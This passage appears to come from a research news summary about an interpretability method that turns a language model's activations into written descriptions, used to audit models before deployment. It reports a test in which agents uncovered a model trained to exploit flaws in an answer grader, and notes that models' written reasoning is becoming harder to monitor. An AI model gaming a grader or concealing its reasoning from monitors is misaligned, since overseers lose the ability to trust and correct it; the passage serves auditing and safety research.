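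The method did well in a test where AI agents investigated a model trained to exploit known flaws in a system for grading answers. The agents could find the cause from the descriptions without access to the model's training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. They revealed latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

But the descriptions often include false details. One mentioned a specific Korean historical text when the passage was only about Korean historical records in general. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred across neighboring words were more likely to be true. False details are a particular problem for audits of race, because the language model that writes the descriptions might add a stereotype that wasn't in the activations. A theme's absence from the descriptions also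 doesn't prove that it was absent from the activations. In the test with the AI agents, descriptions from just before the middle of the model mentioned the flaws in the grading system, but descriptions from a later layer didn't.

Demand for such tools is growing because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported on December 3 that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Lindsey argues that this trend makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy methods that inspect activations directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that Anthropic had already used written descriptions of activations to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before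 deployment.
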